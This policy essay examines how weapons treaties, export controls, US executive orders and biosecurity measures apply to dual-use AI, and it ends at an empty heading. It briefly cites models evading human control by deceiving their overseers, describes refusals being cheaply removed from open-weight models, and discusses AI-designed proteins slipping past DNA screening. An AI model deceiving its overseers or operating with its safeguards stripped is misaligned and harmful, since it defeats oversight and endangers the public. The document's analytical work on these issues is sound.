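# Gaps in the governance of dual-use AI when rules cover one risk area or one country

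## Dual-use AI and what it means for a rule to cover a risk

Dual-use technology can serve both civilian and military purposes or, more broadly, both benefit and serious harm. Industrial chemistry and nuclear physics are the classic examples. Artificial intelligence is dual-use chiefly because of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and were not built for a single application. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) gives two examples. A system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset may also make harmful experiments easier, and a system that helps defenders find weaknesses in software may help attackers exploit them faster. The same model may pose both the biological and the software risk.

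Most of the rules that affect a dual-use AI model were written with one hazard, one sector or one country in mind. A weapons treaty deals with a class of weapon, an export licence with goods that leave a territory, and a research policy with laboratories that take government money. People disagree about whether these rules can together deal with dual-use AI, partly because they use the words "dual-use" and "cover" in different ways.

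### Competing definitions of dual use

In export control, which requires a licence before listed goods, software and technology leave a country, "dual-use" has a military meaning. The main international forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items. Its founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), commits them to ensuring that transfers do not build up military capabilities that undermine regional and international security. To serve that aim, a dual-use item must be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities to be listed, according to guidance collected by the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018).

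The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 starts from the same idea and applies to items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses. According to Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force*, the definition expressly includes anything usable for designing, developing, producing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The regulation also extends slightly beyond military uses and weapons. Exporters need authorisation for surveillance technology that is likely to be used for internal repression, according to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*.

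Biologists and the officials who fund them use the term "dual use" more broadly, and the uses they have in mind need not be military. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined dual use research as legitimate research whose results could be used for "benevolent or harmful purposes". A narrower category, "dual use research of concern", covered life-sciences work whose results someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. The policy also cautioned that its use of "dual use" did not determine which export rules apply, so the US government knowingly used two meanings of the term.

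President Joe Biden carried the wider meaning over to AI in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), created the category of "dual-use foundation model". A model belonged to it if it had all of these features:

- training on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data that people have not labelled);
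- at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts;
- applicability across a wide range of contexts;
- high performance, already present or easy to bring out by modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The definition gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons for non-experts, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous capabilities.

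The example about human control has little to do with "use" in the ordinary sense, because a model that deceives its overseers may do harm even if no soldier or criminal uses it. By then, "dual-use" had come to mean something close to "dangerous in more than one way". The definition was also specific to the order. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that AI researchers use the term "foundation model" without requiring a minimum number of parameters, and that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities.

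That definition lapsed when President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 introduced a different category, the "covered frontier model", which officials are to identify by a classified test of cyber capabilities. The US Government has also replaced the biological term, "dual use research of concern". Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the 2024 policy in July 2026, instead uses "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous.

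### Why a general-purpose model fits badly on a list

A control list works when officials can tell whether an item is on it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) includes detonating cord with more than 64 grams of explosive per metre and certain plastic films more than 0.254 millimetres thick. Officials can check these limits by weighing and measuring the item. The participating states amend the lists at their plenary meetings, most recently in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*. They could in principle add an entry for AI models, but it would be difficult to decide what the entry should say.

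Evans (2009) writes in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* that international export control rests on three assumptions: states can know against whom to direct controls, can control the transfer of technology, and can define the items. General-purpose models weaken all three assumptions, perhaps the third most. One of the Wassenaar criteria for listing an item is the ability to make "a clear and objective specification of the item". A parameter count would meet this criterion, but it measures a model's size, which is only loosely related to its danger. Bengüsu Özcan, a researcher at the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), made a similar point about computing power in CFG's 2024 brief *Double-edged tech*: as algorithms and training data improve, developers may reach risky capabilities with fewer resources, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. A list entry could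 instead name the dangerous capability, but somebody would have to test for it, and tests before release can miss capabilities that emerge afterwards.

Controls on transfer may also miss open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and then run or alter outside the developer's control. A general note to the Wassenaar lists exempts software that is "in the public domain", which on an ordinary reading includes weights that a developer has published for anyone to download. The exemption is sensible for most software, since no licence can recall what everybody already has. But it also makes the lists least likely to cover the models that are hardest to supervise after release.

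EU exporters also need authorisation for items that are not on a control list if the items are intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The Wassenaar states have a similar understanding about embargoed destinations. These provisions avoid the problem of definition, but they depend on information about the buyer and the buyer's purpose, which a developer who posts model weights on a public website does not have.

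American biology policy offers another solution. Under the 2024 rules, research fell into the first of two covered categories only if it involved a listed pathogen or toxin and one of nine listed experimental outcomes, and if misuse was judged capable of serious harm. The US Government describes its 2026 replacement as a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. The rules now apply to work with any biological agent if it could lead to one of seven outcomes with significant negative consequences for society, so they can cover a novel organism that is on no list. But someone has to judge whether the work falls under the definition, and the scientist who wants the grant does this first, in a written attestation. A risk-based rule for AI would probably also make developers the first to judge whether their own work is covered.

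### The claim that partial frameworks fall short

Writing for CFG, Özcan found no multilateral consensus that advanced AI is a dual-use technology, let alone on how to govern it. She saw promise in two proposals, one for a US system that would assess models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate the response, and the other for securing model weights. But she wrote that such "partial frameworks" do not entirely mitigate dual-use risks, because they "focus on one specific risk area or are not based on a multilateral setting".

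The claim worth testing is that partial frameworks leave large risks in place that wider ones would reduce. The weaker claim, that partial frameworks do not remove a risk entirely, is hard to deny but uninformative, because no framework does, and even a worldwide treaty on every hazard would not.

It also contains two claims, and either could be true while the other is false. The first is about domains, meaning risk areas with their own experts and institutions, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. The second is about membership, meaning which countries adopt the rules. If every developer able to build a dangerous model worked under one government, that government could act alone, but it might still fail if its biologists and its cyber specialists each examined only half of what a model can do. If instead the hazards stayed separate and the existing authorities dealt well with each,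 but developers and users worked in dozens of countries, specialised rules would be good enough, provided that enough states adopted them.

The Federation of American Scientists offers some support for the claim about domains. After workshops on biosecurity, cyber, nuclear risk and military AI that drew more than 300 people, its staff concluded that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain". This is the considered view of many specialists rather than a measurement, and the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the project, paid for the work. The conclusion is also compatible with leaving most of the work to specialists in each domain. The law on chemical weapons applies to the weapons themselves, and Özcan herself points out that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is responsible for preventing their spread whether or not AI has helped to make them.

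The claim about membership is open to a similar doubt. Özcan's main example of a unilateral measure is the US ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022. She attributes the ban to rivalry between the two countries, not to an aim of reducing risk worldwide. But she notes that a handful of countries dominate the supply chain for those chips, and she leaves open whether a multilateral agreement would achieve more than a series of unilateral measures by the leading powers. If an agreement would not achieve more, the lack of a multilateral setting matters less than her conclusion implies, at least for hardware.

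In 2024 Özcan saw only limited evidence that existing models made dual-use dangers significantly worse, but that part of the brief is now dated. By July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the US government had required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### Four questions about coverage

Saying that a rule covers a risk may mean no more than that the risk appears in its text. A stricter idea of coverage involves four questions:

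1. Does the text include the risk?
2. Does some body have responsibility for handling it?
3. Does the rule bind the states and firms where the risk arises?
4. Does anyone enforce it?

A risk falls into a scope gap when no framework's text includes it. Under the US biology policy of July 2026, purely computational research may continue, even if it designs novel biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as being of concern. The policy's prohibition applies only when a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will convene a group to monitor developments in computational work. Executive Order 14409, issued seven weeks earlier, sorts models by their cyber capabilities. A model whose danger lies in biological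 design could fall outside both. State laws or company policies may still cover it, so reading a single document isn't enough to establish a scope gap.

A responsibility gap exists when several frameworks relate to a risk but no body is responsible for handling it. Ministers at the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 looked to existing law, including the chemical and biological weapons conventions, to govern AI that could help to generate weapons. The organisations behind such agreements may not have the expertise to find dangerous capabilities in a general-purpose model. Özcan asked whether the OPCW or an AI regulator would act first if the OPCW did find one. She left the question open because no state or institution had answered it.

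A membership gap arises when a framework addresses a risk but does not cover the countries or companies where the risk originates. China does not participate in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so changes to the Arrangement's lists do not bind Chinese developers. The same gap can occur within one country. Review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of "coverage gaps" if major developers decline to take part. The US biology policy binds institutions that receive federal money and only encourages others to follow it.

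Weak enforcement is a separate problem, because a treaty can cover more hazards and gain more signatories without being better enforced. Narrow rules sometimes have strong enforcement. For example, a laboratory that breaches the 2026 biology policy may lose its eligibility for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

Frameworks can thus be broad or narrow in both the hazards and the states they cover, and there are examples of every combination. The right-hand column of the table includes both multilateral frameworks, which are open to most states, and minilateral ones, which are adopted by a small, chosen group of states.

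| | One state | Many states |
|---|---|---|
| **One domain** | US policy on high-risk life-sciences research (2026) | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| **Several domains** | US Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | Bletchley Declaration (2023) |

A framework's breadth is separate from its force. The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI Safety Summit, which 28 countries attended, including the United States and China. Of the four, it comes closest to the breadth Özcan wanted, but it is not binding. Executive Order 14110 covered CBRN weapons, cyberattack and loss of control in a single definition, but it lasted less than fifteen months.

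### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company in country A trains a capable general-purpose model, teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, and publishes the weights. A firm in country B hosts a copy that anyone can download. In country C, a group with no ties to any government downloads the model, removes the refusals, and uses it to plan an attack with both chemical and cyber components. Neither the developer in A nor the host in B has heard of the group.

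Each half of the plot is very likely a crime in C, and ordinary criminal law may be all the police there need if they learn of the plot in time. The earlier chances to intervene are less certain. Officials in A may have tested the model for cyber capabilities but not chemistry, or tested for both in separate offices that never compared results. B may regulate the AI services that firms sell to its residents but have no rule about files sent abroad from its servers. If A's government regrets the release, it can order the company to take the weights down, but that order does not apply to the copy in B, and no government's order can retrieve the copy in C.

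The group chooses its model and its host, so it can look for a pair that no good rule covers. This weakens one defence of specialised and national rules, which is that the plot depends on every one of these steps, so one good rule in one of the three countries might be enough to stop it.

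## How the biological, chemical and nuclear weapons treaties apply to AI

The four main international agreements on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons date from between 1968 and 2004, and none mentions AI. They still apply to it because they prohibit certain weapons and certain kinds of help with making them, whatever tools people use. Three are treaties: the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The fourth, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, deals with terrorists and others who act without a state's authority.

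| | Binds | Forbids states to help | Routine checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological Weapons Convention** (in force 1975) | 189 states | Any state, group of states or international organisation | None, though states may share information |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** (in force 1997) | 193 states | Anyone | States' declarations and OPCW inspections |
| **NPT** (in force 1970) | Nearly all states, with lighter duties for five nuclear powers | States without nuclear weapons | Inspections of nuclear material |
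| **Resolution 1540** (2004) | All states | Non-state actors | States' own reports to a committee |

The count for the chemical convention comes from TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The count for the biological convention comes from a copy of Wikipedia's article *Biological Weapons Convention*, which lists Egypt, Israel and Syria among eight states outside the convention. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, belong to all three treaties, so the membership gap that weakens the Wassenaar lists is much smaller for these treaties.

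### Biological weapons

Parties to the biological convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban applies "whatever their origin or method of production", as quoted in *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The convention has no list of forbidden pathogens, so it covers a virus that an AI model helped to design on the same terms as anthrax, provided that somebody intends it as a weapon. Because the ban includes development, a state weapons programme would, on a natural reading, be in breach while the design was still on a computer.

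The Biological Weapons Convention bans equipment only if it is designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict, and general-purpose AI models aren't designed for that. A government therefore doesn't breach the convention merely because a company on its territory has built a model that could help a weapons programme.

A 2023 demonstration illustrates how much depends on purpose. Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes into a White House office building to brief officials. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly. According to a commentary by RAND, an American research institute, Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe and ideas about the best weather and targets for an attack. RAND concludes that the barriers to engineering a pandemic have fallen.

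The Casagrande episode is poor evidence of a gap in the prohibition but better evidence of a gap in detection. The ban is based on purpose. Casagrande's purpose was peaceful, because he wanted to warn the government, but the same tubes would have been part of a biological weapons effort if they had belonged to someone planning an attack. An official enforcing the ban therefore has to find out what people intend, and the contents of the tubes would have looked the same whatever Casagrande intended. The episode also doesn't show how a novice would have fared, since Casagrande already had the relevant expertise.

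Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to help "any State, group of States or international organizations" make or acquire biological weapons. UNODA's summary is broader and extends the ban to helping "anyone". A government that supplied another state's weapons programme with a model for designing pathogens would violate the article. Advice to a terrorist cell fits the wording less well, because the phrase "any recipient whatsoever" applies to transfers of the agents and weapons themselves. Article IV partly closes this gap by obliging each state to prohibit and prevent the development and production of biological weapons on its territory, which covers private citizens and companies through national law.

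### Chemical weapons

The chemical convention also defines a weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

This definition was tested in February 2026, when five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin that comes from a South American frog and can also be synthesised. The head of the OPCW, which oversees the convention, replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity falls under the convention, regardless of the chemical's origin or how it was produced. He repeated this in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). By the same reasoning, the convention should apply even if an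 AI model worked out how to make the chemical.

The convention's lists of chemicals, called Schedules, determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check, but they do not limit the ban. AI widens the gap between what is banned and what is routinely checked. According to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of scientific advisers, thousands of chemical relatives of known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. The report cites an experiment in which Urbina and colleagues adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model so that it generated tens of thousands of molecules with high predicted toxicity. Turning any of these into a weapon would violate the convention, but chemicals outside the Schedules get much less routine scrutiny. An AI tool may also find a way to make a listed agent from unlisted ingredients.

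The chemical convention has the broadest ban on assistance of the three treaties. It forbids states to assist, encourage or induce "anyone", in any way, to do what it prohibits. States must also extend the prohibitions to people and companies under their jurisdiction. A firm that knowingly tuned a model for a poison-gas plot would therefore face prosecution in any country that had done so.

### Nuclear weapons

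The NPT sets different duties for two groups of states. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines the nuclear-weapon states as those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They may not assist, encourage or induce any other state to acquire a nuclear device. All other parties promise not to make nuclear weapons or "seek or receive any assistance" in making them. That phrase is broad enough to cover a government's use of a foreign company's AI model to design a warhead. However, the treaty does not stop the five nuclear-weapon states from using AI to improve their own arsenals, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

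Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through safeguards on uranium, plutonium and similar material in the peaceful nuclear activities of states without nuclear weapons. Exporters must also make sure that safeguards apply when they supply equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing or producing such material. A general-purpose AI model is neither nuclear material nor equipment of this kind, so the treaty gives nuclear inspectors no reason to examine one.

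AI help with warhead design may matter less than it seems, because even a good design is useless without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and safeguards track these materials whether a physicist or a model did the design work. The NPT thus supports the view that specialised rules can cover AI without changes to their text. The argument is harder to make for biology, where the starting materials are more ordinary and a small sample of a living organism can multiply.

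Nuclear safeguards can also miss violations. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount that an opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The IAEA then inspected, found violations and reported them to the Security Council, since it cannot impose sanctions itself.

### Non-state actors and Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) covers much of what the treaties leave out about terrorists. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind every state, including those that have not joined the treaties. States must not give any form of support to non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from obtaining these weapons, attempting to do so,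 taking part in such efforts as accomplices, or assisting or financing them.

The resolution does not limit assistance to physical goods, so help given through an AI model can qualify. It defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity that does not act under a state's lawful authority, which covers AI companies as well as terrorist cells. However, it leaves the details to national law, and criminal law generally requires an accomplice to know about or intend the crime. A company that releases a general-purpose model, aware only that some stranger might misuse it, would probably not be guilty under most national laws.

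States must also control "related materials" through secure storage, border checks and export licences. The definition includes technology that could be used to design these weapons, which may describe a capable AI model, but only if relevant treaties and arrangements already cover that technology or a state has put it on its own control list. Model weights would therefore count as related material in a country that had listed them, but might not in other countries. The resolution binds all states, yet applying it to AI raises the same difficulty that Wassenaar officials would face in writing a list entry for AI. Any government can resolve this for its own list, and the Council called on states to draw up such lists where necessary.

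The Council enforces the resolution mainly through states' reports on what they have done to carry it out. It set up a committee to receive these reports, with the first due within six months, but gave the committee no inspectors. It also specified that the resolution did not change the responsibilities of the IAEA or the OPCW.

### Inspectors for chemistry, none for biology

The prohibitions cover AI-assisted weapons fairly well, so much depends on whether anyone would notice a violation. The chemical and biological conventions differ greatly in how they detect violations. Under the chemical convention, the OPCW routinely inspects declared sites, verifies the destruction of stockpiles and sends fact-finding missions after alleged attacks. A member state can also request a challenge inspection of another member.

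The biological convention has no organisation to verify compliance. States that suspect a violation may consult one another or ask the Security Council to investigate, where any of the five permanent members can block action. As a result, according to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Union was able to run a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party, and the world learned of it from defectors. They add that the United States rejected a proposed verification method partly because it might expose companies' confidential information. If a state used AI to speed up a biological weapons programme today, a whistleblower or a foreign intelligence service would be more likely to expose it than an inspector.

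An AI-designed toxin would be better covered than an AI-designed virus. Toxins fall under both the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and the OPCW's Director-General said in his statement on epibatidine that the organisation should deal with any toxin used to kill or harm people. Living pathogens fall under the biological convention alone. The same model could therefore help design a toxin weapon and a virus weapon that are equally illegal, but inspectors would look for the toxin at most, because the biological convention has no inspectorate.

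Even with inspectors, compliance with a treaty can be hard to verify. Only seven of the 26 issues that the OPCW had identified in Syria's declarations since 2014 had been resolved by March 2026, according to OPCW records. In January 2026, a team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that might have been chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them a month earlier and that they had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard. This happened even though the authorities were cooperating and the inspectors were looking for large metal objects at a known location, and computer files would be far easier to lose track of.

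AI also weakens some of the clues that inspectors and customs officers rely on. The OPCW's advisers describe "cloud laboratories", where customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment at the provider's site. RAND researchers have identified 15 organisations that run them. A customer could combine an AI planning tool with such a service and never buy a precursor or own any equipment, so monitoring purchases "may provide only a partial picture", according to the OPCW's advisers. The evidence would instead be with the provider, which has the customer's details and a record of every job, but most providers have no direct relationship with the OPCW.

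### AI work inside the treaty bodies

The OPCW has worked more visibly on AI. Its Director-General set up the advisers' working group, which had 15 members from 14 states and met during 2025 in The Hague and Shanghai. The group's March 2026 report makes 16 recommendations, half of which concern the OPCW's own verification, staffing and training. The group wants a system that digitises and translates states' declarations for human experts to check, software that spots anomalies in the declarations, and models that help to identify chemicals from laboratory measurements. It also wants the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, which supports the concern about expertise raised in the CFG brief.

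Other recommendations would have the OPCW keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to those that give the public access without any checks, and talk to them about the risks. The OPCW would also draw up a list of signs of misuse for national authorities to watch for, such as unusual patterns of queries or the use of anonymous connections for sensitive requests. It would use AI planning tools itself to look for routes to chemical weapons that the Schedules do not cover. None of the recommendations would give the OPCW power to inspect or restrict a model.

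When the Director-General addressed the Executive Council on 10 March 2026, the Scientific Advisory Board still had to formally adopt the report before he could endorse it. *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026) welcomed the report at the same session and offered further support. Sabrina Dallafior succeeded him as Director-General in July. In October the United Kingdom urged states to update the convention's verification system in light of new technology, including at the 2028 review conference (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). A month later its delegation told the annual conference that AI could help verification but could also change "the nature and prevalence of the threat" (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

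The biological convention has no scientific advisory board to commission a similar report. In February 2024 IAP, a global network of science academies, held a trial meeting of such a board in Trieste, on AI. The 38 experts, from 32 countries, called for continuous review of AI trends that matter to biology. The convention's members set up a working group in 2022 whose remit includes creating a permanent scientific advisory mechanism, as well as compliance and verification. The group was still negotiating in 2025.

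In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the biological convention by pioneering an AI verification system. The OPCW's plans involve software that searches for anomalies in chemical declarations, and it has decades of compulsory declarations to search. The biological convention relies on information that states choose to share, so its members would have to accept new reporting duties or let the system work from public sources, such as satellite images and scientific papers. AI might make inspections cheaper and reduce how much confidential information people need to see, but a verification system would still need the consent of states, which it has lacked since the 1970s.

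### Who would act first

Özcan asked whether the OPCW or an AI regulator would move first. The 2026 documents allow a more definite answer than she could give.

Suppose that OPCW staff, while compiling the recommended list of companies, find a publicly available model that readily plans synthesis routes to nerve agents. Probably nobody has violated the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the model is not a toxic chemical and neither its developer nor the developer's government intends to poison anyone. Without a suspected violation by a state, an inspection would have little to establish.

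The advisers state that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, although they think it could contribute to certification standards and should join discussions on AI regulation. Its staff could still warn people, but they could not order anyone to do anything. They would probably have no more freedom to act on AI than they have in the OPCW's core work, where their independence is limited. Speaking of alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, the Director-General said that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative in situations such as this" and that the matter lay with the member states.

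The OPCW would therefore most likely contact the company and the government of the country where it is based. That government would be the first body able to compel a change, through an AI regulator if it has one with the necessary powers, otherwise through its police or export-control officials. So the answer to Özcan's question is probably the AI regulator, acting on a warning from the OPCW. This is an inference from what each body is allowed to do, because no agreement assigns the roles. A government without an AI regulator could reply that the convention does not require it to restrict software.

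Developers or government AI institutes may well find the capability before chemical weapons inspectors do, because inspectors do not test models. If an institute found it first, nothing in the convention would oblige its government to tell the OPCW, since declarations to it cover chemicals and the places that produce them. The other members might then hear nothing, even if copies of the model were already running on their territory.

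Overlapping mandates do not necessarily cause problems. The Director-General was content for states to deal with epibatidine under both the biological and chemical conventions. The risk with a dangerous AI model is that each body assumes another is responsible for it. A written agreement on who notifies whom would remove much of that risk without a new treaty.

### The treaties in the hypothetical case

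Suppose that countries A, B and C all belong to the three treaties. The group's chemical plot is a crime in C, whichever molecule the group got from the model, because the chemical convention and Resolution 1540 both require C to criminalize such plots. If C asks, the OPCW can train C's emergency services before an attack and help C's investigators afterwards, as it has done for Ukraine.

Neither country A nor country B has broken a treaty, and neither government helped the group. The developer and the host had never heard of the group, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that either company was an accomplice. Resolution 1540 would require export controls on the model's weights if A had put them on its control list, but A's list has no legal force in B. If the OPCW had learned of the model's abilities earlier, it could have alerted both governments, and B could then have removed its copy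 under whatever domestic law it had.

None of the four instruments covers the cyber half of the plot. If the group had chosen a virus instead of a chemical, C would have had the same duty to prosecute, but no standing inspectorate to help with sampling and analysis. It would have depended on its own laboratories and any help that other governments and the UN were willing to send.

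## Safeguards designed for one hazard: biology and cyberattack

Treaties ban biological weapons, but organisations that are not parties to them do most of the daily work of preventing a biological attack. Each organisation runs a safeguard at one stage between the idea for an attack and an outbreak.

| Step | Main safeguard | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a capable model | Refusals, monitoring of use, checks on users | AI developers |
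| Orders for synthetic DNA or RNA | Screening of sequences and customers | DNA suppliers |
| Laboratory work | Review of risky experiments, physical containment | Scientists, their institutions and funders |
| Detection | Disease surveillance, tracing an outbreak to its source | Health, police and intelligence agencies |

AI companies, software makers and national cyber agencies divide the work of cyber defence in a similar way. If specialised rules can cover dual-use AI in any field, they should be able to do so in biology and cyber defence, which had experts and working procedures long before the current models existed.

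### Access to models

A developer that hosts its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it and reserve some abilities for customers it has checked. All member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, have outlined measures against large-scale misuse in their safety frameworks. Anthropic keeps protein design and other research biology out of general access in its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). That restriction also limits useful research. In the same week, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, wants tiers of access so that legitimate scientists can still use the most sensitive datasets.

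Developers catch some suspicious users. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed in which people hid their country while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

A developer loses these powers when it publishes a model's weights. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models and found them comparable in capability to frontier models. Removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap, she explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). If the group in the hypothetical case had wanted a virus, getting information from an open-weight model would hardly have slowed it down. It would still have needed materials, a working agent and a way to release it, and Guerra describes getting the information as one small step on a long path.

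The best public evidence on how much that step helps a beginner comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched on.

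Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This result does not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. These models probably gave these users a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

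The trial provides little evidence about models released after August 2025, when the newest one that any participant used came out. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes language models as now able to give meaningful technical guidance across the whole process of engineering a pathogen. The organisers also provided the laboratory and its supplies, so participants did not have to obtain them. But the classifiers were off, so the trial does show that even a perfect refusal system could have taken away only the modest advantage that unguarded models gave novices in mid-2025.

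### Orders for synthetic DNA

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can refuse a dangerous order. The supplier checks the sequence for links to pathogens and toxins. If it finds one, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes that responsible suppliers have agreed on a common protocol but cannot force anyone to follow it. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the business. Gammack runs a DNA company and would gain from rules that bind cheaper rivals, but the US government makes the same complaint in the preamble to its new screening policy.

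The White House issued that policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, which may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised.

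This policy does well on three of the four questions about coverage. It covers the risk, it gives NIST and the FBI defined jobs, and an institution that violates it can lose its federal funding for up to five years. It does badly on the fourth, which is whom it binds. It does not apply to private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier. That would close this gap within the United States without a broader rule about AI.

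Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel screening efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that US conditions for market access could spread screening abroad without a treaty. That seems plausible for foreign suppliers that want American customers, but not for those that sell only in their own countries.

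Gaps in screening could remain even if the industry met the field's own goals. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to companies that screen, the industry could reach both goals while roughly 28% of companies still missed a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). The share of orders at risk might be much smaller, because the companies differ in size. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax, which is hard to reconcile with certification because honest buyers need to know who is certified.

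AI can also produce variants of proteins of concern that the screening software misses. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that thousands of these variants went undetected. A team from several sectors then developed and deployed updated software. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by co-author Eric Horvitz, the new version can flag such proteins even after design tools have altered their sequences.

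This episode counts in favour of specialists, because people who understood the screening software found its weakness and repaired it. They were not especially quick, at least in public. Two of the paper's authors had written a first technical report on the problem in October 2023, almost two years before the paper appeared in *Science*. The repair also helps only when orders go to suppliers that screen them.

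### Laboratories and detection

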